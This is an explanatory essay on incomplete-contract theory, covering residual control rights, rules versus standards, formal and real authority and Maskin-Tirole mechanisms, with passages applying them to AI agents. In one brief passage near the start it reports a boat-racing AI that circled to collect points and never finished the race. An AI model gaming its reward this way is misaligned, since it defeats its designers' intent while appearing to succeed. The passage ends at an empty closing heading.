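# Incomplete Contracts, Rules versus Standards, and Delegation to Experts: Bounding an Agent When Contingencies Cannot Be Listed

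## Why can a principal not list everything that might happen?

A person who hands a task to someone else must usually give instructions before knowing what will happen. Economists, lawyers and political scientists have each developed theories about this problem. Economists call the party who delegates the task the principal, and the party who carries it out, and who usually knows more about it, the agent. Examples include patients and surgeons, shareholders and managers, and legislatures and the agencies they set up. A contingency is a possible state of the world that changes what the agent ought to do, and most tasks of any length involve more contingencies than anyone can write down.

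Suppose a town hires an engineer to run the dam above it, and the council writes the instructions. If the reservoir rises above 40 metres, the engineer must open the gates. If it falls below 25 metres, the engineer must keep them shut to save water for the town. The council members have dealt with both floods and droughts. In the third summer, the level drops to 24 metres, and a poisonous alga that nobody in the region has seen before starts spreading through the warm, still water. The engineer can see that a short release would flush most of it out, but the instructions require the gates to stay shut while the water gets worse.

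The council would have avoided this with a complete contract, an enforceable agreement that fixes what each party must do in every contingency. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, call such a contract the ideal way to align an agent with a principal, but say that writing one is routinely impossible. Even a contract that looks complete may leave out exceptions, as in their example of an order for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday at a price of $200. The parties do not mean to require delivery after a hurricane has wiped out the crop, or payment for rotten peas, but the contract doesn't include either exception. Designers of AI systems, for whom the paper was written, have the same problem when they choose a reward function, the formula that scores a system's behaviour. OpenAI once rewarded a system for the points it earned in a boat-racing game,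 and the system went round in circles hitting the targets that earned points and never finished the race.

An incomplete contract, by contrast, depends less on the state of the world than the parties would like. Maskin (2002) gives roughly this definition in *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts*, and acknowledges that it is broad enough to cover some ordinary insurance policies. Tirole (1999), in *Incomplete Contracts*, found no clear definition in the literature, although economists could recognise an incomplete contract when they saw one. The dam contract is incomplete by any definition, since the council would have wanted a clause on algae if someone had raised the matter.

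### Four reasons for gaps

The algae clause is missing because nobody foresaw the event, although it was conceivable. *Recent developments in modeling unforeseen contingencies* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) uses "unforeseen contingency" to mean one that people do not think of when they make their choice, but could typically have included with enough time. A council with another month and a biologist's help might well have listed algae.

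In other cases people can foresee a problem but cannot specify in advance what form it will take. Suppose the council had worried about water quality and told the engineer to release water "if it turns foul". That instruction leaves open which contaminants count and how much of them is too much. In his Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, Hart (2017) gives the example of a power plant that locates next to a coal mine and needs pure coal. So many impurities are possible that the two firms struggle to specify purity when they sign the contract. Ten years later, ash content turns out to be the impurity that matters. High-ash coal is cheaper to dig, and the mine's owner may be able to supply it without breaching the contract.

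A clear clause can also be useless if nobody can prove afterwards whether its condition held. Suppose the engineer opens the gates one night because the hinges are shaking. The mayor is there and feels the shaking too, but no instrument records it. If the mayor later denies it, a court cannot tell who is right. Economists call such an event observable but not verifiable, meaning that the parties can see it happen but whoever enforces the agreement cannot establish that it did.

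Listing contingencies also costs money. The council could foresee, describe and verify hundreds of small ones, such as a jammed debris screen, a canoe race or a broken gauge, but each would take paid hours to draft. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield add the cost of enforcement, since a more complex contract can require more evidence and create more openings for disputes and court mistakes. Maskin does not deny that drafting costs exist, but he leaves them out of his analysis on the ground that economists have no widely accepted way to measure them.

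These reasons call for different remedies. A longer planning meeting might have put algae on the list, but it would not have helped with the shaking hinges, which require a vibration sensor. A sensor would not help a council that cannot say what it means by foul water.

### Gaps that parties leave on purpose

Parties also leave gaps that they could fill. They may expect to know more later and plan to renegotiate, as when the council, awaiting a survey of the valley's fish, signs now and postpones the terms on spring releases. They may count on a third party with better information to complete the contract. For example, the council may promise "fair compensation" for flooded fields and leave the amount to an arbitrator who will have seen the damage. Or a party with private information may keep quiet about a missing contingency because raising it would reveal that information. An engineer who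 suspects a crack in the spillway has a motive not to ask for a clause about cracks. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield include all three in their list of reasons for incompleteness.

Contracts often omit events that the parties could have foreseen and described, so limited foresight and drafting costs cannot be the whole explanation. In *More is Less*, Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart (2024) propose another, based on the idea that people treat a contract's terms as reference points when they bargain later. A clause for some event leaves less to argue about if that event occurs, but the added reference point can make it harder to agree when something else happens. Suppose the town promises the engineer a bonus for night work during floods, and the next emergency is ice. The engineer thinks ice deserves the same bonus, the council disagrees, and they might have settled faster without the flood clause.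 In the model, the incomplete contract is strictly better than the contingent one when the parties agree on a reasonable division of the gains. When they disagree, it can still be better if the extra clause would give them different reference points.

### Risk and unawareness

A council faces risk when it knows what can happen and how likely each possibility is. For example, it can insure against a flood that comes one year in twenty. Unawareness is different from risk because it means not having a possibility in mind at all, even as something unlikely.

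Dekel and colleagues use a basketball fan to illustrate the difference between not knowing an answer and never having thought of the question. The fan may not know how Vancouver did against Sacramento last season, but can go through every pair of teams and recognize that this result is one they don't know. If the fan has never thought of the league putting a team in Toulouse, they don't know whether it will, and they are also unaware that they don't know.

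Someone might reply that an unforeseen event is just an event with a probability of zero. A second example of theirs shows why it is not. A person can spend some money on an umbrella, save it, or invest it in Haiti, with these payoffs:

| What happens | Umbrella | Save | Invest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain, revolution in Haiti | 5 | 0 | −100 |
| Rain, no revolution | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| No rain, revolution in Haiti | 6 | 8 | −100 |
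| No rain, no revolution | 6 | 8 | 10 |

Suppose that the chance of rain is 50 per cent, and that the person has thought only about the weather, tacitly assuming that Haiti is calm. The umbrella is then worth 5.5 on average, while saving is worth 4 and the investment is worth 10, so the person invests in Haiti. Then a friend remarks that there might or might not be a revolution. The remark is true whatever happens, so it carries no information in the usual sense, but it can change the decision. If the person now considers a revolution and puts its chance at 5 per cent, the investment is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5, and the person buys the umbrella instead. A person who had already considered a revolution and given it a probability of zero would have ignored the friend.

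The distinction matters when parties choose how long a contract should last. One advantage of a short contract is that the near future is easier to anticipate than the distant future. Parties who merely gave distant surprises a probability of zero would see no harm in leaving them out of a long contract, so they would not see this advantage.

Ambiguity falls between risk and unawareness. People facing it know what might happen but not how likely each possibility is. In 1998 Dekel and colleagues doubted that anyone could formally distinguish ambiguity from unawareness, because a person in either condition may behave cautiously. Kochov (2018), in *A behavioral definition of unforeseen contingencies*, distinguished them by looking at choices that people make over time. The person in Kochov's model is aware of being unaware, like a sensible council that suspects its list is too short but cannot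 say what is missing.

### Events that no finite description captures

*Undescribable Events* (Al-Najjar, Anderlini and Felli, 2003) argues that the council might be unable to write the contract even if it had the whole list, with correct probabilities, and a court that could verify anything. The paper's opening example is Justice Potter Stewart of the US Supreme Court, who in a 1964 case declined to define hard-core pornography but said "I know it when I see it". Another example is academic tenure. A department could grant tenure to anyone with a fixed number of papers in a top journal, and publishing such a rule would save committee work and head off accusations of bias. But the three economists knew of no research department in the United States with a complete rule for tenure. Committees decide case by case because any short rule would give the wrong result for too many candidates.

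In the model, a state of the world is an infinite list of yes-or-no features, and a contract can mention any finite number of them, but not all. Two people who dislike risk want to insure each other. One receives a unit of wealth if an event Z occurs, and the other receives it if Z does not occur. Ideally, they would sign a contract under which whoever receives the unit shares it with the other, so that each person ends up with the same amount whether or not Z occurs.

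Now let Z have two properties. Its probability μ(Z) lies strictly between 0 and 1, so that there is something to insure. And for every event A that the parties can describe in finitely many features, and that has a positive probability,

μ(Z | A) = μ(Z).

Learning that A has happened does not help anyone predict Z. In the dam example, Z might be "a case in which a good engineer would open the gates", and hold half the time. If the council writes the condition "level above 38 metres", Z holds in half of the cases that meet it. If the council adds heavy rain, and then a south wind, the share is still half. However many conditions it adds, the clause picks out the right cases no better than a coin toss, even though the engineer recognises each one when it occurs.

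The best finite contract is then no contract at all. A payment that depends on A varies without tracking Z, so it only adds risk, and both parties would prefer a constant payment equal to its average. The party who receives the offer will not agree to pay a fixed sum for nothing, and the party who makes the offer has no reason to give one away, so the constant payment is zero. Events like Z exist in the model. If a fair coin toss decides whether each state belongs to Z, then by the law of large numbers half of the states in every describable set of positive probability will be in Z.

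Al-Najjar and colleagues claim more than that contracts are finite and the world is not. In *Incomplete written contracts*, Anderlini and Felli (1994) modelled written contracts as algorithms and found that, with a continuum of states and ordinary probabilities, a finite contract can usually come as close to the ideal as the parties wish. To rule out that approximation, Al-Najjar and colleagues need two unusual assumptions. The first is that the states are countable, meaning they can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The second is that probabilities add up across finitely many separate events but not across infinitely many. Each single state has a probability of zero, although all of them together have a probability of one. Al-Najjar and colleagues prove that any model with the features they want needs both assumptions, and they concede that anyone who rejects these assumptions has in effect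 rejected the formal notion of an event too complex to describe.

The theorem establishes that the idea is coherent, though with a drawback, and leaves open how often such events occur. The tenure committee is better evidence on that question. Real cases probably lie in the middle ground that the paper also allows for, where the best available contract is worth having but still leaves exceptions, as the council's flood clause does. Whether indescribability leaves the parties worse off is a separate dispute. Maskin argues that it need not if they can foresee the probabilities of their payoffs.

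### Three ways to set bounds anyway

A principal who cannot list every situation can still settle who will decide in the unlisted ones. Hart recalls that he and Sanford Grossman made progress in 1983 once they asked who has the right to decide about the things a contract leaves out. They called this the residual control right and identified it with ownership. According to the Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2016) on Hart's award, the main idea of the field is that parties who cannot specify what to do must specify who decides when they disagree. For the dam, the council could have given either the engineer or the mayor the right to decide in any situation the instructions did not cover.

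The principal can also choose how precise to make the command. Lawmakers fix the content of a rule, such as a speed limit, before people act, whereas a judge or other adjudicator settles the content of a standard, such as "drive with reasonable care", afterwards. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) bases its economic analysis of the choice on this difference in timing and treats how detailed a law should be as a separate question. "Open the gates at 40 metres" is a rule. If the council had instead written "run the dam with due care for the town", the engineer could have flushed out the algae in August and defended the decision in September.

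The principal can instead leave the decision to the expert and limit the choices. Tirole, following Herbert Simon, describes authority as the right to pick a decision from an allowed set. Economists who study delegation use the term "delegation set" for the actions from which the agent may choose freely. The council might let the engineer release anything between 5 and 50 cubic metres of water a second, with the upper limit chosen to protect the houses downstream. A range like that would have permitted the August release, and the council would have needed to know about the houses, but not about algae, to write it.

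## Who should decide when the contract is silent?

If the council lets the engineer decide whatever the instructions leave open, the engineer can respond to a surprise immediately, but the town must accept the result. If the mayor decides, the engineer must ask first. Economists first studied this choice inside firms, where bosses routinely settle questions that contracts don't cover.

Simon (1951), in *A Formal Theory of the Employment Relationship*, compared employment with an ordinary sale. The parties to a sale agree on what the seller will deliver, whereas a worker lets the boss pick the tasks later, within limits that Simon called the worker's "area of acceptance". A clerk may accept an order to type letters instead of filing them, but not an order to paint the office. Simon's model shows when both sides would prefer employment to a sale, and how wide the boss's authority should be.

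The parties could also do without a boss and renegotiate whenever something changes. Williamson (2009), in *Transaction Cost Economics*, explains when that goes wrong. Most gaps in a contract do little harm. The dangerous ones arise after someone has made a specific investment, one that loses value in any other use. A factory may get twenty bids for a part, but once the winner has built special moulds and learned how the factory works, neither side can easily replace the other. If a large disturbance then creates a situation the contract doesn't cover, each can exploit the other's dependence. Williamson expects such transactions to move inside a single firm, where a common boss can order changes and disputes are settled internally. Incentives are weaker inside a firm, however, because a division's manager no longer keeps its profits. By 2006 economists had run more than 800 tests of this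 theory, with broadly favourable results.

A merged firm should always beat separate firms if its owner left each division alone except when stepping in raised total profit. Williamson argues that nobody can enforce the promises this would take. The owner controls the accounts and can shift profit away from a division, or claim that an intervention was necessary when it was not. The division's manager may neglect machines that now belong to someone else.

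Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, thought that earlier work by Williamson and others had not explained what a merger changes. A supplier who drove a hard bargain as an owner is just as self-interested after becoming an employee. A buyer can arrange by contract to audit the supplier's books without buying the company. Grossman and Hart concluded that a merger changes who holds the residual control rights.

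### Ownership as the fallback

Their simplest example is a publisher who orders a fixed number of copies from a printer. The book sells unexpectedly well, and the contract does not mention a second run. Whoever owns the press decides whether there will be one. The publisher could have bought a specific right to a second run in advance, but there are too many rights like this to list, and it may be cheaper to buy the press and get all of them at once.

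The model has two dates. At the first, the parties sign a contract that only assigns ownership, because they cannot yet describe the decisions they will face. Each party then makes an investment that the contract also cannot cover, such as the effort of setting up a well-run plant. At the second date, both parties can see what the contract left out, and they bargain over it. Since they have the same information and bargaining costs nothing, they always agree on the best decision, and ownership affects only how they divide the gain. If the talks fail, an owner can do as they like with the asset, so any deal has to leave them at least as well off as they would be without one. Grossman and Hart assume that the parties split equally whatever the deal adds.

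Suppose a miller could spend 40 learning to grind a new kind of wheat, which would raise the value of the mill's output by 60. The investment is worth making because it yields 20 more than it costs. But nobody can say in advance which wheat will sell, and a court could not verify how well the miller had learned to grind it.

If a grain merchant owns the mill, the merchant can shut the miller out when the wheat arrives. The miller's new skill is useless without the mill, and the merchant cannot get the extra 60 without the skill, so they bargain and take 30 each. The miller has already spent 40 on learning the skill and so loses 10. A miller who expects this does not learn to grind the wheat. Economists call this the hold-up problem. If the miller owns the mill, nobody can shut them out. They keep the whole 60 and gain 20, so they invest.

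Under the equal split, the return on an investment is

½ × (gain if the talks fail) + ½ × (gain if the parties agree).

This is ½ × 0 + ½ × 60 = 30 for a miller who does not own the mill, and ½ × 60 + ½ × 60 = 60 for one who does. The talks never fail in the model, but half of the incentive to invest still depends on what would happen if they did.

The merchant cannot solve the problem by paying the miller in advance, because the miller could take the money and learn nothing. Hart points out that an upfront payment works only when the parties can write the investment itself into a contract. The model assumes that the parties cannot contract around hold-up, though Tirole and other critics doubt this would be true of rational parties who foresee it.

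### What the other party loses

Now suppose the merchant can invest too, by spending 40 to develop a finer flour that any competent miller could produce, but only at this mill. The merchant keeps the full gain from the flour if the merchant owns the mill, but must share it equally if the miller does, just as the miller had to before. The table shows the total gain, net of costs, for different values of the merchant's investment when the miller's is still worth 60.

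| Merchant's investment adds | Merchant's half, if the miller owns the mill | Total net gain, miller owns | Total net gain, merchant owns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 30, so the merchant does not invest | 20 | 20 |
| 75 | 37.5, so the merchant does not invest | 20 | 35 |
| 90 | 45, so the merchant invests | 70 | 50 |

In the top row, ownership decides only which investment goes ahead. When the merchant's investment adds 75, it is worth more than the miller's, so the merchant should own the mill. When it adds 90, the merchant would invest even for half the gain, so the miller should own the mill and both will invest. The mill should go to the party whose behaviour would improve with ownership, even if the other party's investment is more valuable.

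Grossman and Hart add that when investments can vary in size, an owner may invest too much, because some of the spending pays off mainly by improving the owner's position if the talks fail. When each party keeps its own asset, both are likely to invest moderately, which can be better than having one invest heavily and the other hardly at all.

Grossman and Hart use the same reasoning to answer the puzzle about merging everything. An owner cannot make a binding promise to intervene only when it helps, because residual rights are by definition powers that nobody could list beforehand. A mine manager who becomes an employee needs the new owner's permission to try out an idea, and the owner can demand a share of the gains in return. Managers who expect this have less reason to look for ideas.

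### Owning the yacht

Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, extended the theory to many people and many assets. They defined ownership as the right to exclude others from using an asset. An owner can dismiss one worker and keep the rest, whereas a customer of someone else's firm can only stop dealing with the whole firm.

In their example, a chef and a skipper work on a luxury yacht whose only possible customer is a tycoon. The chef can spend 100 to learn a cuisine that the tycoon values at 240. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef later needs both the skipper and the tycoon to agree. A three-way split gives the chef 80, so the chef does not learn the cuisine. If the tycoon owns the yacht, the chef can ignore the skipper, whom the tycoon could easily replace. The chef then gets half of 240, or 120, which covers the cost. The chef would get the same 120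 as owner of the yacht, because nobody else would buy the meals.

Suppose the skipper can also spend 100 on studying the local islands, which adds another 240 to the value of the trip. The skipper will do so if either the skipper or the tycoon owns the yacht, but not if the chef does. The chef and the skipper will both invest only if the tycoon owns the yacht, even though the tycoon invests nothing. In this model, the best owner of an asset can be someone indispensable who has no important decision to make.

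Splitting ownership of the yacht would be worse. Suppose other customers can now use it, the tycoon also has an investment to make, and each person's investment again adds 240. If the chef owned the galley and the skipper owned the hull, the tycoon would need both to agree and would keep only 80 of the 240 from the tycoon's investment. If the chef owned the whole yacht, the tycoon would keep 120, the chef's return would rise from 120 to 240, and the skipper would be no worse off. Hart and Moore conclude that the same party should own assets that are useless apart.

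All of this depends on whether the owner can replace people. Grossman and Hart imagine a client who buys a law firm with one lawyer. The client gets the desks and the lease, but may be no better able than before to get a special service from the lawyer. Hart notes that an indispensable mine manager could demand a huge pay rise for switching to cleaner coal, whoever owned the mine. The same would be true of an AI agent that nobody could replace.

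### Does ownership follow the theory?

Grossman and Hart applied the theory to American insurance. Some agents own their client lists and can move clients to another insurer, while for others the insurer owns the list. An agent who works hard for a client is paid mainly through commissions on later renewals, and the insurer can wipe out those commissions by raising prices or letting its service decline. Owning the list protects the agent against this, so agents should own the list where renewals depend heavily on their effort. Agents who owned their lists brought in about 65 per cent of premiums for property and casualty insurance, where clients often switch, but only about 12 per cent for life insurance, where they seldom do.

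These figures fit the theory, but other explanations are possible. Howard Marvel had proposed that insurers who attract clients by advertising need to stop agents from taking those clients elsewhere. Grossman and Hart replied that his account did not explain the gap between life and property insurance.

A change in technology can provide a sharper test. An on-board computer records how a driver treats a truck, so a trucking firm can reward careful driving directly and has less need to make the driver an owner. Under the residual-rights theory, the firm should then own the truck, as VoxEU explains. Hart counts studies of this industry by George Baker and Thomas Hubbard among the evidence that ownership affects investments that contracts cannot cover.

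Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny have also applied the theory to prisons. Governments write long contracts with private prison companies, covering food, hygiene, health care and education. The contracts leave large gaps on the use of force and the quality of the guards, and a company can save money by hiring unqualified guards. Hart cites evidence of more violence in private prisons. But a private warden also has more reason to find better ways of rehabilitating people, so the three economists think the case for private provision is stronger for halfway houses than for maximum-security prisons.

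A contract can shift control from one party to another as circumstances change. Steven Kaplan and Per Strömberg studied contracts between start-ups and their venture capitalists. They found that investors often gain control of the board if earnings or net worth fall below a stated level, and that founders keep or regain control when the firm does well. Such a contract needs only one verifiable number to determine who has control, and it can leave out a list of the decisions that party will make.

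### Formal and real authority

Someone who holds the right to decide may know too little to use it. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what is decided. Shareholders have formal authority over a board, but the board often follows the executives, who approve what the divisions propose.

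Suppose the council hires the engineer to help it choose a site for a second spillway. Several sites look alike on the map, and at least one would be a disaster. Both study the sites. The council learns the facts with probability E and the engineer with probability e, and each can raise its probability by working harder. The council's favourite site is worth B to the council, and the engineer's favourite is worth b to the engineer, perhaps because it would make a more interesting job. Because their interests partly overlap, the engineer's favourite gives the council αB on average, and the council's favourite gives the engineer βb on average, where α and β are positive and at most 1.

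If the council holds formal authority and learns the facts, it picks its favourite site. If only the engineer learns them, the engineer proposes a site. The council approves it because the proposal is worth αB on average, while building nothing is worth zero and picking a site blindly could end in disaster. The engineer then has real authority without formal authority. If neither learns the facts, the council builds nothing.

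Before subtracting the cost of effort, the engineer can therefore expect

Eβb + (1 − E)eb.

The engineer's own effort affects only the second term, because an informed council ignores the proposal. The engineer keeps working until

(1 − E)b = marginal cost of effort,

where the marginal cost is the cost of raising e slightly. The more likely the council is to know the facts, the less often the engineer's work will count, and the less of it the engineer will do.

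If the council gives the engineer formal authority, the condition becomes (1 − βE)b = marginal cost of effort. An informed engineer now always gets their favourite site, and the council's knowledge matters only when the engineer has none. The engineer puts in more effort than before whenever β is below 1, but the council loses the power to overrule the engineer when both know the facts.

Some invented numbers show how the two effects trade off. Let B and b each be 100, α be 0.8 and β be 0.5, and let the marginal cost of the engineer's effort be 100e. If we hold E fixed and leave out the council's own cost of learning, the council can expect the following.

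| Council's chance of knowing (E) | Engineer's effort (e), council decides | Council's payoff | Engineer's effort (e), engineer decides | Council's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 74.8 | 0.95 | 76.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 69.2 | 0.85 | 72.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 83.2 | 0.60 | 80.0 |

When the council keeps the decision, raising E from 0.1 to 0.3 makes it worse off, because it loses more from the engineer's slacking than it gains from its own knowledge. At either value it would do better to delegate. At 0.8 it knows enough to manage with little help and should keep the decision. Aghion and Tirole similarly expect companies to keep control of the activities they know best from experience.

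The result depends on the kind of task. In the usual model of supervision, both sides know in advance what counts as misconduct, such as embezzlement or tax evasion, and closer scrutiny improves behaviour. Here the engineer's job is to discover what the council should do, and scrutiny lowers the reward for discovering it. A principal who wants both honesty and ideas from an agent may find that closer supervision makes the agent more honest but discourages ideas.

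A principal who doesn't understand a proposal can still use formal authority to demand evidence, so approval is also less automatic than in the simple model. If the engineer might favour a site that would harm the town, and can produce proof about it, the council can refuse to approve anything until the engineer has ruled that site out.

Aghion and Tirole list several conditions that shift real authority to the agent. A principal who oversees too many activities cannot study each one, and an urgent decision leaves no time for study. For example, outside examiners who first see a thesis when the final copy arrives usually have to accept it. A subordinate may also withhold information that would help the principal investigate, and does better by doing so if their interests differ enough. An agent who holds formal authority has no reason to fear a better-informed principal.

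### Two applications to AI

*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) applies the property-rights model to AI agents that work inside a person's online accounts. A user who is allowed to book hotels on a website may want an agent to log in and do it. The user invests in instructions and checks, the company that provides the agent invests in adapting it to the site, and the platform that runs the website invests in defences against fraud. They cannot fully specify these investments in advance. The asset in dispute is the right to decide whether the user must operate the account by hand.

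If the platform has the right to decide whether an agent gets access, it can block the agent after the others have invested, or charge them for access. This is the hold-up problem again, so the user and provider invest too little. If the user has that right, the user invests more, but the provider spends too little on safety because it does not bear all the losses when an agent overloads the site or leaks other people's data. Zhang and Xu propose that the platform should have to admit any agent that passes a certification test on matters such as user consent, audit records and traffic limits, but be free to refuse the rest. In their simulations, this rule loses less value than either alternative. They chose the numbers to illustrate the mechanism, so the simulations do not show how large the gain would be on any real platform. A test can also cover only risks that someone has described and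 can check, so for any new risk, much would depend on who had the right to revise the test.

*Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) examines organisations that take advice from a commercial AI model. The supplier has already trained the model towards values such as safety and honesty, which is known as alignment. The organisation can change its prompts and procedures, but not that training. Managers keep formal authority over each decision, but the supplier limits which recommendations they can get. Park calls this stacked delegation, because the organisation delegates judgement to a system whose limits a third party controls.

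Park measures how far a model's behaviour would have to move from its neutral starting point before it recommended the other of two options. If the model favours one option with probability p under neutral wording, the distance it must at least be able to cover is

½ ln[1 / (4p(1 − p))].

This is about 0.51 when p is 0.9 and 1.61 when p is 0.99, so a strong initial leaning is much harder to reverse than a moderate one, whatever reasons the organisation gives.

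Park gave 20 two-option business decisions to OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and two versions of Meta's Llama, one from before alignment and one from after. The aligned Llama was substantially less able to change its recommendation when circumstances justified it. A separate ranking task showed that alignment had also changed which stakeholders the model put first. The commercial models were at least as rigid as the aligned Llama, but that evidence is weaker. Park could not compare them with unaligned versions, and a model may stick to a recommendation because it is a good one. Some of the rigidity is deliberate, since the training that stops a model from endorsing harmful actions also narrows the legitimate advice it can give. Park's experiments do not cover organisations that host a model themselves and control its alignment.

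## If the parties can foresee the payoffs, do unforeseen events matter?

In most models of incomplete contracts, the parties cannot describe what will happen, but they can forecast their payoffs and choose their investments accordingly. Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, argued that people who can forecast this much can also write much better contracts than the models allow.

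According to Maskin and Tirole's irrelevance theorem, parties who can assign probabilities to their future payoffs lose nothing by being unable to describe the physical states that will produce those payoffs. They sign a contract that refers only to payoffs, and fill in the physical details once they know them. Suppose a buyer will need one particular good, worth 50, but nobody can yet say which. Any other good will be worth nothing. The contract can let the seller describe a good later, and let the buyer take it for 50 or refuse it and pay nothing. The seller will then offer the right good, because the buyer would refuse any other. The parties can divide the gain with a payment when they sign.

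The theorem requires that both parties learn the true state when it occurs and that a court can verify whether a proposed action is feasible. The parties must be able to describe a fallback in advance, such as not trading. They must also either be risk-averse or bind themselves not to renegotiate.

A further, less obvious condition, which Maskin and Tirole call welfare-neutrality, is that the ideal contract must treat two states alike if the parties have the same preferences over their options in both. In one of their examples, a worker makes a widget, and hard work makes high quality more likely but does not guarantee it. The widget comes out blue if the worker tried hard and red if not, and nobody cares about the colour. If the parties can foresee the colours, the contract can pay the worker for a blue widget and nothing for a red one, so a worker who tries hard bears no risk. If they cannot,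 pay has to depend on quality, and a worker who tries hard can lose pay through bad luck. Asking the parties about the colour afterwards would not help, because the colour does not affect what either of them wants.

Much ordinary delegation does not meet this condition. When a principal pays an agent according to profit, for example, the profit usually doesn't affect what either party wants next, so the parties have to describe the measure in advance. Maskin and Tirole accept this but say that virtually all the incomplete-contract models they knew of met the condition.

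The theorem also doesn't imply that the parties will do as well as they would under a complete contract. As Maskin points out, a court may be unable to verify something important, such as how hard someone worked, and the parties may lose from that however well they can describe the future. Under the theorem, being unable to describe the future adds no further loss.

### How a challenge exposes a lie

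Suppose a workshop will design a new controller for the dam's gates, but nobody can describe it yet. The workshop can spend 20 on research, which would make the controller worth 100 to the council. The council can spend 10 on a survey of the gates, which would lower the cost of building the controller to 40. Both parties will know the value and the cost when the time comes, but a court will not.

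In Maskin's contract, the council later announces the value and the workshop announces the cost. The price is the sum of the two announcements plus a constant that the parties fix when they sign. If the constant is −65, honest announcements give a price of 100 + 40 − 65 = 75. After paying for the research and the survey, each party gains 15.

This formula solves the hold-up problem by giving each party the whole return on its own investment, which ownership of the mill could do for only one party at a time. If the workshop's research adds 1 to the value, the price the workshop receives rises by 1. If the council's survey cuts the cost by 1, the price the council pays falls by 1.

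But the formula also gives the council a reason to lie. If it announces 80 instead of 100, the price drops from 75 to 55. The contract therefore lets the workshop challenge the announcement.

1. The council immediately pays the workshop a fine of 50.
2. The workshop offers the council a choice between "no trade, no payment" and "trade at 90".
3. If the council trades, the challenge has succeeded, and the workshop keeps the fine.
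4. If the council chooses not to trade, the challenge has failed, and the workshop pays 100 to a third party.

A council that told the truth would lose 10 by paying 90 for something worth 80, so it declines to trade. A council that lied would gain 10 by paying 90 for something worth 100, so it trades, and trading exposes its lie. The table leaves out the money already spent on research.

| After the council announces 80 | True value 100 | True value 80 |
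|---|---|---|
| Council's choice | Trades at 90 | Does not trade |
| Workshop's gain if it challenges | 50 + 90 − 40 = 100 | 50 − 100 = −50 |
| Workshop's gain if it does not | 55 − 40 = 15 | 55 − 40 = 15 |

The workshop therefore challenges lies and leaves honest announcements alone. Ignoring the cost of the survey, a council that lies ends up with 100 − 90 − 50 = −40, while an honest one gets 100 − 75 = 25, so the council tells the truth. The council can challenge the workshop's announcement about cost in the same way, which keeps the workshop honest too. If everyone reasons correctly, nobody makes a challenge or pays a fine.

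Economists call this method subgame-perfect implementation. Each party chooses its move by working out what the other would rationally do at every later step. Moore and Repullo introduced the method in 1988, and Maskin and Tirole extended it to cases where the parties cannot describe their options in advance.

Their general version could require one party to list every available action and its value to each side. They show that the parties can usually avoid this. One party proposes a single action, and the other either accepts it or pays a small fee to start the full procedure. Since both can predict how the full procedure would end, the proposer offers roughly that result and the other party accepts.

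Maskin does not suggest that anyone uses contracts like this one, although he thinks auctions and options often follow a similar logic. He says that if existing institutions do worse than his mechanism, someone needs to explain why the market has not supplied better ones.

### Renegotiating the fines

One possible explanation is that the parties would not let the fines stand. The workshop has to pay a fine for a failed challenge, but the fine cannot go to the council, because a council that had lied would then refuse to trade, preferring to receive 100 rather than gain 10. The fine must go to an outsider, but both parties would rather keep the money between them. They can replace that part of the contract with an agreement that the workshop pays 50 to the council and nothing to the outsider. A lying council that expects this deal will refuse to trade at 90 and get back the whole fine it has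 just paid.

The models in Ilya Segal's work and in Hart and Moore's *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* (1999) assume that the parties cannot commit not to renegotiate and that the number of possible states is vast. Under these assumptions, mechanisms like Maskin's achieve nothing, and the parties do just as well without a contract.

Maskin and Tirole see no obvious reason why rational parties could not write an irrevocable contract, since some trusts are already irrevocable. The parties could register the contract publicly and carry out its procedure in front of an arbitrator. They could also add a clause under which anyone who produces evidence of a second, secret contract collects a large penalty from the other party, which would give each a reason to inform on the other. Hart replied that the parties might get around a ban on second contracts by dealing through a middleman. Maskin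 and Tirole answer that the original contract could forbid such deals as part of the punishment for breaking it. They accept that renegotiation is common in practice, but think that economists still lack a theory of why rational people would let it constrain them.

Maskin's other answer works even if the parties can renegotiate. It replaces the workshop's payment to an outsider with a coin toss. On heads, the workshop pays the council a large sum, and on tails it receives the same sum from the council. The toss is worth nothing to the council on average, so a council that does not mind risk has no reason to make a valid challenge fail.

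The workshop does dislike risk. Suppose it has 1,000, and its satisfaction depends on the logarithm of its wealth. A coin toss for 600 would leave it with either 400 or 1,600, which it would value the same as having √(400 × 1,600) = 800 for certain. The toss is therefore as bad as a fine of 200, and a toss for 800 is as bad as a fine of 400. Raising the stakes can punish the workshop more without rewarding the council.

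A computer carries out the toss the moment the council makes its choice, so the parties have no time to cancel it after a challenge fails. They could cancel it before the council chooses. If the workshop has challenged an honest announcement, both parties expect the challenge to fail and would gain by cancelling the toss. But the council can demand a share of that gain, and if the stakes are high enough, the workshop still ends up worse off than if it had not made the challenge. If the council has lied, both parties expect it to trade, so they expect no toss. The workshop would refuse to cancel the toss in any case, because doing so might tempt the council to make the challenge fail.

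This defence is logically sound, but it requires a risk-averse party and stakes large enough to deter it. Maskin and Tirole's proof puts no limit on what a party can be made to pay, although they conjecture that small penalties would be enough. They also found that the condition about treating similar states alike is harder to meet when the parties can renegotiate, so being unable to describe the future is more likely to matter in that case.

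Maskin also concedes a more basic weakness, which is that his mechanism relies heavily on people's ability to foresee their payoffs, and real people may lack that ability. Bounded rationality, meaning limits on how well people can reason and forecast, might then explain why contracts are incomplete, but in 2002 he knew of no useful model of it. Maskin and Tirole intended their mechanisms to show what fully rational people could achieve, so they do not accept that the theorem fails if the mechanisms look unrealistic. If real contracts look different, they think economists should model people as less rational.

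### Do people tell the truth?

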